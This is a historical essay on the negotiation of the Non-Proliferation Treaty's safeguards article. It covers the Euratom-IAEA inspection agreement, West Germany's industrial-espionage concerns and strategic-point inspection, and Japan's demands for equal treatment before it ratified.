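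Bunn credits the comparison to ACDA's deputy director, who was Adrian Fisher. This is hard to reconcile with Fisher's memorandum, which argued against a treaty text based on the same idea. Fisher may have supported verification as a way of running inspections but opposed it as treaty language, or Bunn may have credited the wrong person.

The comparison also left open the hardest question, which was how much access inspectors should have. An auditor who only reads a company's ledgers learns much less than one who counts the stock in the warehouse. The 1958 agreement had given the Americans access to little more than the accounting records, and not all of those. Euratom wanted the IAEA to have roughly the same access, while the Soviet Union wanted it to have much more. For most of 1967, neither side would leave the matter to a later negotiation.

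### Agreements "together with other States"

The two delegations in Geneva found a way to postpone the issue. In the spring and summer of 1967, Bunn and Timerbaev, each with a colleague, held unofficial talks. M. V. Antyasov had pointed out to his colleagues in the Soviet delegation that the Latin American treaty, signed that February, let its parties make "multilateral or bilateral" agreements with the IAEA. Timerbaev proposed a similar provision, under which a non-nuclear state would have to conclude an agreement with the IAEA but could do so "either individually or together with other States".

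The Latin American precedent helped because it came from neither superpower, and the IAEA's statute already allowed agreements of this kind. Even so, Moscow would not accept the word "multilateral" in the new treaty. The Soviet delegates could accept "together with other States", and they understood that Euratom would negotiate for its members. Timerbaev adds that the wording did not single out Western Europe, since the socialist countries could have set up their own system and made the same kind of agreement.

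Foster put the Americans' practical argument for a collective agreement to the Soviet side on 26 August. Euratom owned the material the IAEA would inspect. At four Euratom plants, even the host country's officials could not inspect without Euratom's consent. A state negotiating alone would therefore have been offering access it did not fully control.

West Germany found a flaw in the formula, because Euratom was a supranational body with its own legal powers, which was different from its members acting "together". Instead of amending the formula, the Americans addressed the problem in a statement to the Geneva committee when they presented the complete draft on 18 January 1968. They said the IAEA could make an agreement with another international organisation whose work was related to its own and whose members included the parties concerned. The Soviet delegates had known for months that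 the Americans would say this, and did not object.

### What the European Commission would accept

The European Commission, which by then ran Euratom as well as the Common Market, took a harder line than some of the member states. In a memorandum of 13 September 1967, it told the Council of Ministers that the Soviet and American positions on inspection were gradually converging. According to the U.S. Department of State's history, which evidently describes the same document, the Commission considered itself competent to negotiate with the IAEA but did not think it could let the IAEA verify more than the United States did under the 1958 agreement.

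This would have left the IAEA with very little to do, since the Americans could not compare Euratom's records with the material. ACDA saw "virtually no chance" of an agreement on such terms. The position briefly looked even worse because, in the first translation from the French, the Commission ruled out any agreement with the IAEA at all. The delegation in Geneva pointed out that the French phrase could also mean "just any sort of agreement".

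France was another possible obstacle. Its foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told the American ambassador that Euratom could not act without France and that France would not take part. The delegation in Geneva was alarmed and saw no point in protecting a right that Euratom could not use. But Bertrand Goldschmidt told the Americans in Vienna that France would not object to an agreement once the others had signed the treaty, and he turned out to be right.

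The United States set out its position to its allies on 5 October, when Robert Schaetzel's aide-memoire, *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), went to Commissioner Martino in Brussels and the NATO governments also received an American aide-memoire. The United States was prepared to accept the Soviet draft of 1 September as it stood, because it believed the draft let the Euratom countries negotiate collectively and left room for verification. It expected the eventual agreement to fall between a complete duplication of Euratom's work and a "paper inspection" of its records. It also pointed out that the IAEA could not apply safeguards in the Euratom countries until the two organisations had agreed on them.

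The Commission was not satisfied, and on 12 October it proposed that the IAEA verify Euratom's system by "mutually approved scientific methods", a phrase from the 1958 agreement. It warned that a Dutch amendment would simply put IAEA controls on top of Euratom's. Later that month, Brandt told Rusk that the Commission had found every American and Soviet draft incompatible with the Rome Treaty.

The five governments did not insist on a text of their own. At the end of October they agreed on five principles and left the Americans to negotiate the wording with Moscow. Most of what they wanted found its way into the treaty or into the arrangements around it:

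- Safeguards should apply to nuclear material and not to plants. The final article does this.
- Safeguards in their countries should rest on an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA. The article allows one without naming Euratom.
- The IAEA should verify Euratom's safeguards. The article does not mention this, but the Americans told the Geneva committee that the IAEA should make "appropriate use of existing records and safeguards".
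- Nuclear supplies should continue until there was an agreement. The Americans promised this privately.
- Nothing in the article, such as a time limit, should weaken Euratom's hand. The article kept its time limit, but the members avoided it by putting off ratification.

Delaying ratification was partly an American suggestion. When Foster sent the 1 September text to Washington, he noted that the Euratom countries could start talks with the IAEA at once and withhold ratification "if negotiations became sticky". Each of the five declared on signing the treaty that it would not ratify until there was a satisfactory agreement. This reversed the position of March 1967, when a failure to agree within the three-year limit would have brought in the IAEA's safeguards automatically. Now a failure to agree would keep West Germany and Italy out of the treaty.

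Euratom could not delay indefinitely, though. Once the treaty was in force, its condition on exports would bind Euratom's suppliers, and the United States might not have kept its promise to continue supplying Euratom if the talks had broken down.

### How the two inspectorates divided the work

Talks with the IAEA began on 9 November 1971, after the agency had settled its general rules for inspection under the treaty. The sources disagree about when the Council of Ministers authorised the talks. Shaker gives September, while a note to the text published as *Agreement on Safeguards Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1973) cites a directive of 20 December. The formal directive may have followed the opening session. The negotiators produced a text in July 1972 after seven rounds, and both organisations approved it that September.

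The parties signed the agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973. In *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, an article for the IAEA's bulletin that year, David Fischer called it the most important agreement so far for carrying out the treaty's safeguards. It covered seven states, because Denmark and Ireland had joined the Community in January and had to replace their own recent IAEA agreements with this one. The agency circulated it on 14 September 1973 as INFCIRC/193, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* and the other parties. It entered into force on 21 February 1977, according to a later IAEA notice under the same title.

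Shaker attributes most of the delay to Euratom's regulations, which dated from 1959 and 1960 and did not meet the IAEA's requirements. The Community wanted a single new regulation for all its members. Two of them by then, Britain and France, were nuclear-weapon states, and France had not signed the treaty. The result kept French civil plants under the same Euratom rules as German ones, which addressed part of West Germany's original complaint.

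Under the agreement and its protocol, Euratom keeps its own safeguards system and inspectors, and supplies the IAEA with information and reports on nuclear material. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings to establish for itself that nobody has diverted material to explosives, and it may make independent measurements and observations. It must consider how effective Euratom's system is when deciding how much to check, and both sides must avoid unnecessary duplication. The seven states count as a single area for inspection. A liaison committee from the two organisations deals with problems.

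The IAEA now had the right to make its own measurements as well as check Euratom's accounts. The United States had never obtained that much from Euratom, and the Commission had been unwilling to consider it in 1967. The Soviet Union got the outside inspectors it had wanted in West Germany, but only seven years after the treaty came into force. The French journalist Geneviève Tabouis, whom Timerbaev quotes with approval, thought Moscow had won the argument over Article III outright. Goldschmidt also considered the concession to the Community small, because the IAEA treated Euratom much as it treated any other country's national accounting system.

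Both judgements seem to underrate what Euratom kept. Its members had preserved their inspectorate and their common market, and had gained a say in the terms by refusing to ratify. They also obtained joint inspections with the IAEA, which the agency had not quite expected. Shaker notes that the IAEA could still reach its own conclusions, but he thought it too early to tell how credible the system would be. Japan, which had objected to special treatment for Euratom, later secured similar terms for its national system.

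The agreement mattered to the IAEA as much for its size as for its terms, because it brought more than half of the nuclear power plants in non-nuclear states under the treaty's safeguards. By the middle of 1979, the IAEA and Euratom had agreed detailed inspection arrangements for 189 of the 214 installations in the seven countries and were still negotiating over the rest.

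## Why did West Germany fear industrial espionage?

West German firms already admitted Euratom's inspectors, some of whom came from neighbouring countries with their own nuclear industries. The treaty would add inspectors from the IAEA, whose members included the Soviet Union and its allies. Early in 1967, West German politicians, industrialists and scientists began to warn that the IAEA inspectors would steal commercial secrets.

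West Germans expected a great deal of their nuclear industry. By the end of 1966, nine nuclear power stations and experimental reactors were running or under construction, an investment of more than 1.7 billion marks. Gerhard Stoltenberg, the minister for scientific research, gave these figures in a parliamentary debate recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *106. Sitzung* (1967). He foresaw hundreds of thousands of jobs and an export market worth billions. He had particular hopes for the fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes, and thought it would cut energy prices by 30 to 40%.

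Some of the warnings were extravagant. Fritz Berg, the president of the industry federation, said one could calculate when an unamended treaty would return the country to the level of an agrarian state. The former chancellor Konrad Adenauer called the treaty the Morgenthau Plan squared, after a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Both remarks appear in *Bonn und die Bombe* (Küntzel 2014), a history first published in 1992. Küntzel severely criticizes West German nuclear policy, but he interviewed dozens of the officials involved.

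West Germany feared that it would lose commercial knowledge through inspection and gain none in return. To do the job, an inspector had to see something of a plant's design, how much material passed through it and how well the process worked. Some inspectors came from communist countries or from countries that sold reactors and fuel. Competitors in the nuclear-weapon states did not have to admit inspectors.

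### What an inspector could learn

Inspecting an ordinary power reactor reveals the fewest commercial secrets. Its fuel comes in assemblies that an inspector can count and identify, and the material inside stays sealed until someone reprocesses it. To estimate how much plutonium has formed, the inspector also needs the operating records, which show the reactor's power output, its shutdowns and how much energy it got from each load of fuel. These figures would interest a competitor, but a firm that hopes to export reactors presumably has to show customers most of them anyway. The experimental breeders were more sensitive because West Germany hoped to sell their still unproven designs.

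Some of the figures an inspector needs at a nuclear fuel plant are also the firm's secrets. Uranium arrives in bulk and leaves as finished rods. To account for all of it, an inspector must know how much came in, how enriched it was, how much went into the rods and how much became scrap. Someone who knows the business could use these figures to work out how efficient the plant is and something about the fuel it makes.

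In May 1968, Rolf Ramisch of the West German foreign ministry's disarmament section told Australian diplomats at the United Nations that German industry still considered espionage a major concern in making and processing fuel, according to their cable to the Department of External Affairs (1968) in Canberra. Small adjustments to the fuel could matter a good deal economically in the long run. He said some American fuel companies had the same concern.

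West Germany had no enrichment plant to protect in 1967. Stoltenberg told parliament that building one with existing methods would cost 800 million to a billion marks, and that it could not compete with the American plants. But he wanted to keep open the option of using a cheaper method, and West Germany was already working with the Netherlands on one such method, the gas centrifuge.

Even an inspector who stayed outside the machine hall could learn something about such a plant's economics. All the uranium-235 that goes in must come out again, either in the product or in the waste. If x is the share of uranium-235 in each, the feed needed for every kilogram of product is

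feed ÷ product = (x_product − x_waste) ÷ (x_feed − x_waste).

A plant making fuel with 3% uranium-235 from natural uranium (0.711%) needs about 5.5 kilograms of feed per kilogram of product if its waste contains 0.2% uranium-235, and about 6.6 kilograms if the waste contains 0.3%. An inspector who knows the amounts of feed and product can therefore calculate the percentage left in the waste, which depends on the operator's enrichment costs. But these figures do not show how to build a centrifuge, which an inspector could learn only by getting close to the machines.

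### The inspectors and the firms they did not inspect

Thomas Hughes, the State Department's head of intelligence, told Rusk on 1 March 1967 that those who feared espionage included the Christian Democrat Erik Blumenfeld, the Bavarian conservative Karl Theodor zu Guttenberg and various scientists (Hughes, 1967, *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*). The United States answered that a state could refuse any inspector it did not want, and that inspection procedures did not permit espionage in any case.

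West Germany could use its right of refusal to keep out Soviet inspectors. According to Küntzel, the United States and Britain also came to accept that a state could turn away inspectors from any country that did not allow inspections at home. But inspectors of any nationality would send their reports to the IAEA in Vienna, where West Germany had little influence. Only three of the agency's 150 senior administrators were West German in 1967, whereas West Germany paid about a third of Euratom's budget. Ramisch also complained that the Soviet Union was training scientists from non-nuclear countries as IAEA inspectors. He worried less about theft than about the agency giving too much weight to Soviet views of what West Germany might do.

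Euratom's inspections weaken the espionage argument. On paper, Euratom's inspectors had wider access than the IAEA's could expect, yet West Germany defended them. West German firms could tolerate foreigners seeing their secrets as long as the foreigners belonged to a small group of allies who were subject to the same inspection.

The complaint about uninspected rivals was accurate, since the treaty would not require inspection of American and British firms. But inspecting American plants would only expose American firms to the same risk, without protecting any German secrets. Küntzel suggests a more practical motive for the complaint, that the nuclear-weapon states would have a reason to keep inspection light if their own plants were inspected.

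Nobody seems to have had much evidence that inspection had harmed a business. In 1967 Rudolf Botzian and Uwe Nerlich studied the question at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a research institute that advised the government. In confidential papers quoted by Küntzel, the institute said that IAEA inspections had so far satisfied those involved, and that it could not clearly judge whether stricter inspections would obstruct peaceful work. Botzian and Nerlich still recommended rejecting stricter inspections for the time being, partly because patent protection was weak and East and West were likely to interpret the treaty differently.

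So the risk was plausible for fuel plants and future enrichment plants, but small for ordinary reactors. Better procedures could reduce it, and West Germany soon began to propose some.

### Black boxes on the chimney

On 17 February 1967, officials from several ministries met in Bonn to settle what West Germany wanted. In his summary, Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's commissioner for disarmament, said he would prefer no inspection article at all. If there had to be one, it should cover only the treaty's actual purpose and apply equally to all civil industry, including that of the nuclear-weapon states. He also wanted lasting protection for Euratom's interests. He wanted as few human inspectors as possible and modern automatic devices at the important points of the fuel cycle, described in the minutes quoted by Küntzel as "black boxes on the chimney". On the same day the cabinet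 adopted the principle that inspection must not hinder German research or the economic use of nuclear energy.

Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, told the Bundestag on 27 April that the government assumed inspection would not disrupt a plant's operations or expose manufacturing secrets. Inspectors would check the flow of fuel at "strategic points", using automatic instruments where possible. He conceded that these instruments did not yet exist, but said West Germany would work with its allies and international organisations to develop them. He thought automation could keep the cost of inspection low. Stoltenberg added that the government could not have reached its negotiating results without its scientists.

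Much of the technical thinking came from Karlsruhe, which had a large nuclear research centre, and Küntzel calls the result the Karlsruhe doctrine. Under it, inspectors treat a plant, or one section of it, as a closed box. Instruments measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves. The difference should equal the change in the stock inside. If it does, within measurement error, the inspector does not need to know what happens between the measuring points. Strategic points are the places where such measurements are enough.

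In practice, a plant cannot stay completely closed to inspectors. A measuring point is useful only if material can't bypass it, so inspectors must first study the plant's layout, which is part of what the firms wanted to protect. They must also check the stock inside from time to time.

Instruments do not eliminate measurement error either. Ramisch put the uncertainty of the IAEA's system at 1 to 2%, and said that this fraction of the plutonium expected in 1980 would be enough for several hundred weapons. He concluded that black-box methods were urgently needed. The Australians noted that he seemed to ignore that most of this plutonium would be unsuitable for weapons. His conclusion also depends on the instruments measuring more accurately than inspectors with samples and scales.

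Küntzel finds it paradoxical that West Germany treated the fast breeder, which would put tons of plutonium into commercial use, as a reason to make inspection less intrusive. This is a fair criticism of the motive, but perhaps less fair of the use of instruments, because a reliable instrument can monitor a pipe all year, while an inspector sees it only during a visit.

### How the idea entered the treaty

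The preamble to the American draft of 3 April 1967 supported research to "reduce the access to processes and facilities necessary for effective safeguards". By 17 April the Americans had replaced this passage with one supporting the principle of effectively safeguarding "the flow of source and special fissionable materials" with instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin, 1967), a State Department briefing for President Johnson's trip to Adenauer's funeral, contains both versions.

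Malin reports that most of the changes made since December responded directly to German requests. He does not say whether this passage was one of them, but it closely fits Schnippenkötter's instructions, and Brandt used much the same terms in the Bundestag ten days later. The new wording was probably also easier to defend in Geneva, because it made effective inspection the aim and no longer referred to reducing access.

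The treaty's final preamble keeps the passage, adding only that the work on instruments is to take place "within the framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards system" (English text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). West Germany could improve the IAEA's methods, but it could not use the preamble to set up a rival system.

The April redraft also added a sentence to Article III itself, requiring states to carry out inspection "in a manner designed to avoid hampering the economic or technological development" of the inspected countries. The Soviet delegation in Geneva rejected the American draft on 27 April, the day of Brandt's speech, but the sentence survived and became the core of paragraph 3.

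In its final form, paragraph 3 also requires inspection to comply with Article IV, the article on peaceful technology, and to avoid hampering international cooperation and trade in nuclear material and equipment. It ends by referring to "the principle of safeguarding set forth in the Preamble". This helped West Germany because a preamble by itself creates no obligation, and the reference brought strategic points into the binding text. How firmly it did so is debatable, because the sentence is so long that its closing words may apply only to trade.

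Paragraph 3 of Article III does not mention commercial secrets or specify who decides whether an inspection is hampering anyone. West Germany had to pursue both points in the negotiations over the IAEA's 1971 rules, which included provisions on secrecy.

### Was espionage the real objection?

Brandt told the Bundestag that Soviet officials accused West Germany of using its requests to hide an ambition to get nuclear weapons. He denied any such ambition.

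American officials were sceptical too. Hughes found the economic objections specific, and compelling to the people who made them, but did not believe that they reached "the heart of West German opposition". He thought the strongest feelings were psychological, political and military. Many West Germans suspected that the United States had made a deal with the Soviet Union behind their backs. They did not want to rank permanently below Britain and France, and conservatives wanted to keep open the possibility of a European nuclear force. Malin traced all the German problems to one "unspoken consideration", a reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for ever while the Soviet Union still blocked German reunification.

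An American intelligence estimate of 1966 concluded that West Germany could produce enough fissionable material for a weapon within two years, according to the National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic "Defenseless"*. The American embassy suspected that some critics of the treaty wanted to keep this possibility open, but it had no evidence that any of them wanted to start a weapons programme at the time.

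West Germany's commercial arguments came after its security ones. In Küntzel's chronology, the government's first response to the new draft, on 4 January 1967, dealt only with security. On 20 January a secret foreign ministry paper asked for compensation for the technological disadvantages of forgoing weapons research. Three days later Botzian and Nerlich advised the government to demand concessions in the civil field, and by 1 February Brandt was raising the industrial consequences in parliament. A simple explanation for this order is that the articles Bonn received in December were about weapons and alliances, and the Americans did not hand over their text on inspection until 31 January. The government could also have been trying out arguments until it found one that other countries would support, but that explanation is less simple.

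The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* places Schnippenkötter among the treaty's opponents, along with Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO. The two preferred to ask what a good treaty would look like, implying that nobody could get one, while some conservatives rejected the treaty outright. Schnippenkötter, who summed up the government's demands on inspection, therefore had a reason to make them hard to meet. By May 1968 he was telling the Australians that worries about espionage were "a dead issue".

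Ramisch contradicted him in the same round of talks. Both men had an interest in encouraging Australian doubts about the treaty, so neither is a neutral witness. But Ramisch's account is more convincing on this point because he named the kinds of plant at risk and gave a technical reason. His claim about American fuel companies, if true, also supports his account, since those companies had no quarrel with the treaty over Germany's status. West Germany also kept working on instruments long after the slogans of early 1967 had served their purpose, and in July 1970 the IAEA held a symposium in Karlsruhe and published the proceedings as *Safeguards Techniques* (1970).

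Küntzel hypothesizes that West Germany may have wanted to hide research on the effects of nuclear weapons that would have been awkward to explain as purely civil. A phrase in the Botzian and Nerlich paper about "closing the technological gap" prompted the idea. His main support is Brandt's remark in the Bundestag on 27 April that non-nuclear states, at least in the West, should share in the results of the nuclear powers' military work. He adds in a note that the defence ministry official who coordinated the weapons-effects research had opposed IAEA inspection of it in 1965. But Brandt was answering a question about civil nuclear energy, and the other evidence is not enough to establish what the government was thinking in 1967.

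For the leading politicians, espionage was probably one part of a larger fear of Soviet interference. The US Embassy Bonn's *Vice President's Visit III* (1967) records Kiesinger telling the American vice president, Hubert Humphrey, that his main political problem with the treaty was the Soviet Union. He said it had attacked, slandered and threatened his country for years and would now take part, directly or indirectly, in controlling the safeguards. Such interference could do great damage even if nobody stole a design. Werner Marx, a Christian Democrat who specialised in defence, warned that the Soviets could paralyse whole branches of industry by claiming that West Germany was secretly arming.

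Hughes therefore seems right about opposition to the treaty as a whole. Firms that made and processed fuel had a real concern about inspection, but this does not explain why ministers were willing to break up a government over the treaty.

### A divided cabinet

Kiesinger governed in a coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian allies (CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD). On 11 January 1967 the cabinet agreed in principle not to oppose the treaty. According to an American visitor who had spoken to many senior officials, Kiesinger was the only CDU or CSU minister at the meeting who supported joining. The Social Democrats Brandt and Herbert Wehner were also in favour, though Brandt had conditions.

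Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister and CSU leader, was the fiercest opponent. He called the treaty a "super-Yalta", and in February he wrote to Kiesinger that he would fight it and joining was unthinkable while he was a minister. Hughes passed on an estimate that up to 70 CDU and CSU deputies would vote against the treaty even with some changes. If Kiesinger pressed ahead without enough concessions, he might have to rely on the SPD, the opposition and a minority of his own party.

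The dispute continued after Article III was completed in January 1968. Kiesinger called the article progress at a government defence council meeting, according to the US Embassy Bonn's *FRG Defense Council Meeting on NPT* (1968), but he still wanted improvements to it and protection against Soviet pressure. In July Brandt urged him to sign the treaty by early autumn, because the credibility of West Germany's détente policy depended on it. The disagreement deepened after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Strauss told party colleagues that he would end the CSU's joint parliamentary group with the CDU if the government prepared to sign.

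Kiesinger asked his diplomats what would happen if West Germany stayed out of the treaty. Grewe thought the treaty's failure would benefit NATO, and Schnippenkötter expected the damage to be "objectively low". Others in the foreign ministry disagreed so strongly that one official could find no common denominator. The Deutscher Bundestag's *214. Sitzung* (1969) records that in February 1969 CDU and CSU deputies asked the government about remarks the two ambassadors had made at a defence conference in Munich. Kiesinger put off the decision until the election that September, and the coalition survived until then.

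### Signature with conditions

After the election, Brandt became chancellor in a coalition with the liberal Free Democrats that excluded the CDU and the CSU. His government signed the treaty in Washington, London and Moscow on 28 November 1969. The German record gives that date for all three capitals, and Italy signed in January 1969. Bunn must therefore be mistaken in remembering that every Euratom member except France signed on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature.

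With its signature West Germany delivered a long statement and a note, which a lawyers' association reproduces in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975*. Several of the points concern the industrial arguments of 1967:

- Inspection must apply only to nuclear material and must follow the principle of strategic points. West Germany "insists" on this, although the treaty's preamble only supports work towards it.
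- Nobody may prohibit peaceful nuclear work, or refuse to supply a non-nuclear state, merely by alleging that the work or the supplies could serve to make weapons. This answers Marx's fear of Soviet accusations.
- The American and British promises to open their civil plants to inspection are of "vital importance" for equal opportunities.

The documents do not mention espionage or trade secrets. By then West Germany was asking for limits on where inspectors worked and for equal treatment of its competitors, and such limits would also protect secrets. The statement could not change the treaty for anyone else. But West Germany, like its Euratom partners, was withholding ratification until there was an agreement with the IAEA, and the statement set out what that agreement would have to contain. Brandt had already said in March 1969 that West Germany should use the treaty's withdrawal clause at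 once if anyone seriously tried to obstruct its peaceful use of nuclear energy.

Ratification took more than five years. Brandt's government sent parliament the bill in 1973, after the Euratom agreement was ready, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973) shows. The Bundestag voted on it in February 1974, and West Germany deposited its ratification on 2 May 1975. It attached a shorter declaration, which added that inspection would not lead to discrimination against the German nuclear industry in international competition. IAEA inspectors began work in West Germany in 1977, a few weeks after the Euratom agreement came into force.

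## What did Japan object to, and what did it obtain?

Japan wanted the nuclear powers to open their civil plants to inspection on the same terms as everyone else, and it wanted the IAEA to treat it as favorably as Euratom. The nuclear powers never accepted an obligation to open their plants on those terms, but by 1977 Japan had a written guarantee of treatment as good as Euratom's.

### The demand to inspect the nuclear powers

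The United States had nominated Japan for the Geneva committee in 1961, but the Soviet Union refused. Japan therefore lobbied both governments directly, and in May 1967 William Foster of ACDA came to Tokyo at the request of the foreign minister, Takeo Miki. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Purnell, 1967) is the American embassy's record of their meeting.

Miki had recently told the Soviet chargé d'affaires that nuclear and non-nuclear countries should undergo the same inspection procedures, and he hoped Foster could persuade Moscow. Foster said he had tried hard and failed, because the Soviets were "violently opposed to any inspection on their territory". The United States and Britain had offered to open their own civil plants, but Foster did not yet want Miki to announce this. Miki suggested that the non-nuclear countries press the point together, and Foster agreed. Willy Brandt was due in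 Tokyo that week, and Miki planned to ask him for a joint statement on equal inspection.

Miki also worried about energy. Japan was importing over 100 million tons of oil a year, and he wanted assurance that the treaty would not hinder nuclear research and development. Foster pointed to a guarantee of peaceful uses that the Americans had just moved from the preamble into Article III, and said this was a response to Japan's concern. Malin's briefing had credited most of that spring's changes to German requests. Both allies may well have asked for the same thing, but the Americans also had a reason to let each believe that it had been heard.

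### What the ministry counted as won

*How Our Claim was Incorporated into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a paper by the disarmament office of the Japanese Foreign Ministry dated 16 October 1969, lists Japan's demands, the dates on which Japanese officials made them, and what became of each. The table gives the main ones. Its last column follows the text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* where the ministry's description is too favourable.

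| Demand | First request listed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of civil plants in nuclear-weapon states | 10 April 1967 | Refused, though the US and Britain made voluntary offers |
| Safeguards on material and not on facilities | 16 September 1967 | Article III, paragraph 1 |
| No hindrance to economic and technological development | 16 September 1967 | Article III, paragraph 3 |
| A guarantee of peaceful uses in the main text | 10 April 1967 | Article IV |
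| Freedom to have peaceful nuclear explosives, if anyone can tell them from weapons | 10 April 1967 | Refused |
| An article on disarmament | 10 April 1967 | Article VI, a duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Regular review conferences | 28 December 1966 | Article VIII: one after five years, and more if a majority asks |
| No special rights for nuclear powers over amendments | 7 January 1967 | Article VIII: they keep a veto, and members of the IAEA's board get one too |
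| A right to withdraw | 13 February 1967 | Article X |

(The ministry dates the request on peaceful uses to April 1969, which must be a slip, because the treaty had by then been open for signature for nine months.)

Japan did not obtain equal inspection of the nuclear powers, and it was also refused on peaceful explosives. The office concluded that Japan had obtained everything except equal inspection, although its own list includes the other refusal. Foster had told Miki that he saw no possibility of an explosive device that could be distinguished from a weapon. In May 1968 Japan's ambassador to the United Nations, Tsuruoka, announced that the ban would no longer apply if science ever made the distinction possible, but Japan's reading of the treaty did not bind other governments. Japan has since given up the idea and opposes all nuclear explosions.

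The claim of success on amendments is also doubtful. Japan had wanted to remove the nuclear powers' veto over amendments, but instead it got a veto too, for as long as it sat on the IAEA's board. Foster had mentioned this solution to Miki in May 1967 as a British suggestion.

Even where the treaty contains what Japan asked for, Japan was not necessarily the cause. The 1963 test ban already had a withdrawal clause in almost the same words. The Americans had added a sentence about not hampering development to their own draft in April 1967, five months before the first Japanese request on the list. Foster was already arguing that safeguards should follow material when Japan's ambassadors raised the point with Fisher and Roshchin in mid-September. The timing was still useful, because the Americans did not remove the sentence on facilities until 2 November. Japan's support probably helped show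 that the objection was not only European. The ministry itself notes that Sweden, Mexico and others made some of the same requests.

The officials who wrote the list had spent almost three years on these demands, and the government was about to decide whether to sign, so they had good reason to overstate Japan's influence on the treaty. The foreign minister, Kiichi Aichi, used two of their examples in parliament in March 1970, saying that the disarmament article and the five-yearly reviews particularly reflected Japan's views. The list is good evidence of what Japan asked for, since its dates are specific and Purnell's record confirms that Miki was raising several of these points in the spring of 1967, but it is much weaker evidence of why the treaty changed.

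It also leaves out Euratom. The ministry was listing what had gone into the treaty, and equality with Euratom depended on an agreement with the IAEA that did not yet exist.

### From the nuclear powers to Euratom

The Japan Times, citing declassified diplomatic papers, reports that Tokyo and Washington clashed in 1969. Japan was still arguing for equality with the nuclear powers in its dealings with the IAEA, while the agency held that only non-nuclear states had to accept inspection. After the United States strongly resisted, Japan sought instead to be treated like Euratom.

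Japan demanded equality with Euratom earlier than this account suggests. Tsuruoka called for "identical standards" in a speech on 10 May 1968, which the Australian Department of External Affairs received by cable. According to the ministry's list, he also repeated the demand for inspection of the nuclear powers in that speech. Japan pursued both demands for a time, but after the American refusal in 1969 it could still hope to win only equality with Euratom.

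The ministry blamed the Soviet Union's "stubborn refusal" for the failure to bind the nuclear powers, whereas the newspaper stresses American resistance. Both explanations are plausible, since Moscow had blocked the demand during the drafting and by 1969 Washington was defending a finished treaty. Equality with Euratom was easier to grant because the IAEA could agree to it on its own, without a change to the treaty or a concession from any nuclear power.

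Moscow was meanwhile pressing Japan to sign. On 4 September 1969 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Aichi it was "not understandable" that the only nation to have suffered atomic bombing was unwilling to sign, according to The Japan Times' *Japan opted out of nukes in 69* (2007). Aichi replied that Japan was capable of arming itself with nuclear weapons but had sworn not to, and he did not commit to signing.

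Japan signed on 3 February 1970, a month before the treaty came into force. The government feared that further delay would make other countries suspect it of wanting a bomb, and it thought it could press its demands more effectively if it signed before the treaty took effect. *我が国の取組み* ("Japan's efforts"), a chapter of a Japan Atomic Energy Agency handbook, gives these reasons and reprints the long statement Japan issued on signing.

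The government warned in that statement that ratification would depend on the terms of inspection. Japan's agreement with the IAEA must not put it at a substantial disadvantage compared with agreements that other parties made "individually or jointly with other countries", a phrase that evidently meant Euratom. Japan wanted inspection to take place at strategic points, make use of each country's own control system and protect industrial secrets. It also wanted the new inspection to replace the safeguards in its existing agreements with the United States, Britain and Canada. Like West Germany two months earlier, Japan insisted that peaceful nuclear work should not be prohibited merely because it could also serve to make explosives.

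Masako Toki writes in *Sixty Years After the Nuclear Devastation, Japan’s Role in the NPT* that Japan also would not sign until the United States promised not to interfere with Japan's plans to reprocess spent fuel. The ministry's papers of 1969, 1974 and 1975 do not mention such a promise, though a private assurance might not have appeared in them.

### Talks that did not start the clock

Japan wanted to know the terms of inspection before it ratified the treaty. But formal talks would have started the treaty's eighteen-month limit for bringing an inspection agreement into force, and the government had not yet decided to join.

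Japan's solution was to hold "preliminary negotiations", which began in 1972. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's internal memorandum *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (January 1975) explains that these talks did not count as negotiations under Article III and that the IAEA had clearly accepted this. Japan could therefore bargain without a time limit or a promise to ratify.

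In November 1973, seven months after Euratom signed its agreement with the IAEA, Japan reached an agreement in principle. The IAEA would inspect Japan by the same method and with the same workload as in the Euratom countries if Japan organised a national system to account for and control nuclear material. To do so, Japan had to create the technical conditions for domestic inspections like Euratom's.

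At the time of the memorandum, Japan was still preparing this system and planned to resume the talks when it was ready. According to JAEA, the two sides agreed in February 1975 to simplify the IAEA's inspections and use Japan's own accounting as fully as possible.

### The opponents at home

By August 1974 the government also had to persuade parliament to ratify the treaty. That month the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* listed the arguments on both sides in a table. It names a Professor Nozawa of the Tokyo Institute of Technology among those who expected inspection to leak industrial secrets and hold back the nuclear industry. Nozawa also thought that Japan would not need to worry about its fuel supply if it stayed out of the treaty.

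The nuclear industry itself wanted Japan to join the treaty so that it could count on international cooperation and a stable supply of fuel. In February 1975 its association, the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, publicly called for early ratification in *核兵器不拡散条約の早期批准に関する提言* (1975). These were the firms whose secrets were supposedly at risk, whereas German industrialists had led some of the protests in 1967. The comparison is a little unfair to the Germans, because the IAEA had adopted its new inspection rules in the meantime.

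On secrets, the ministry replied that the new rules were simpler than the existing ones and protected confidential information better. It added that almost all of Japan's nuclear material was already under IAEA safeguards through its agreements with supplier countries. *核不拡散年表*, a JAEA chronology, shows that the IAEA had taken over these inspections under agreements that Japan made with Canada in 1966, Britain in 1967 and the United States in 1968. The existing inspections seem to be the ministry's best argument, because staying out of the treaty would not have ended them and would have kept them under rules that Japan liked less.

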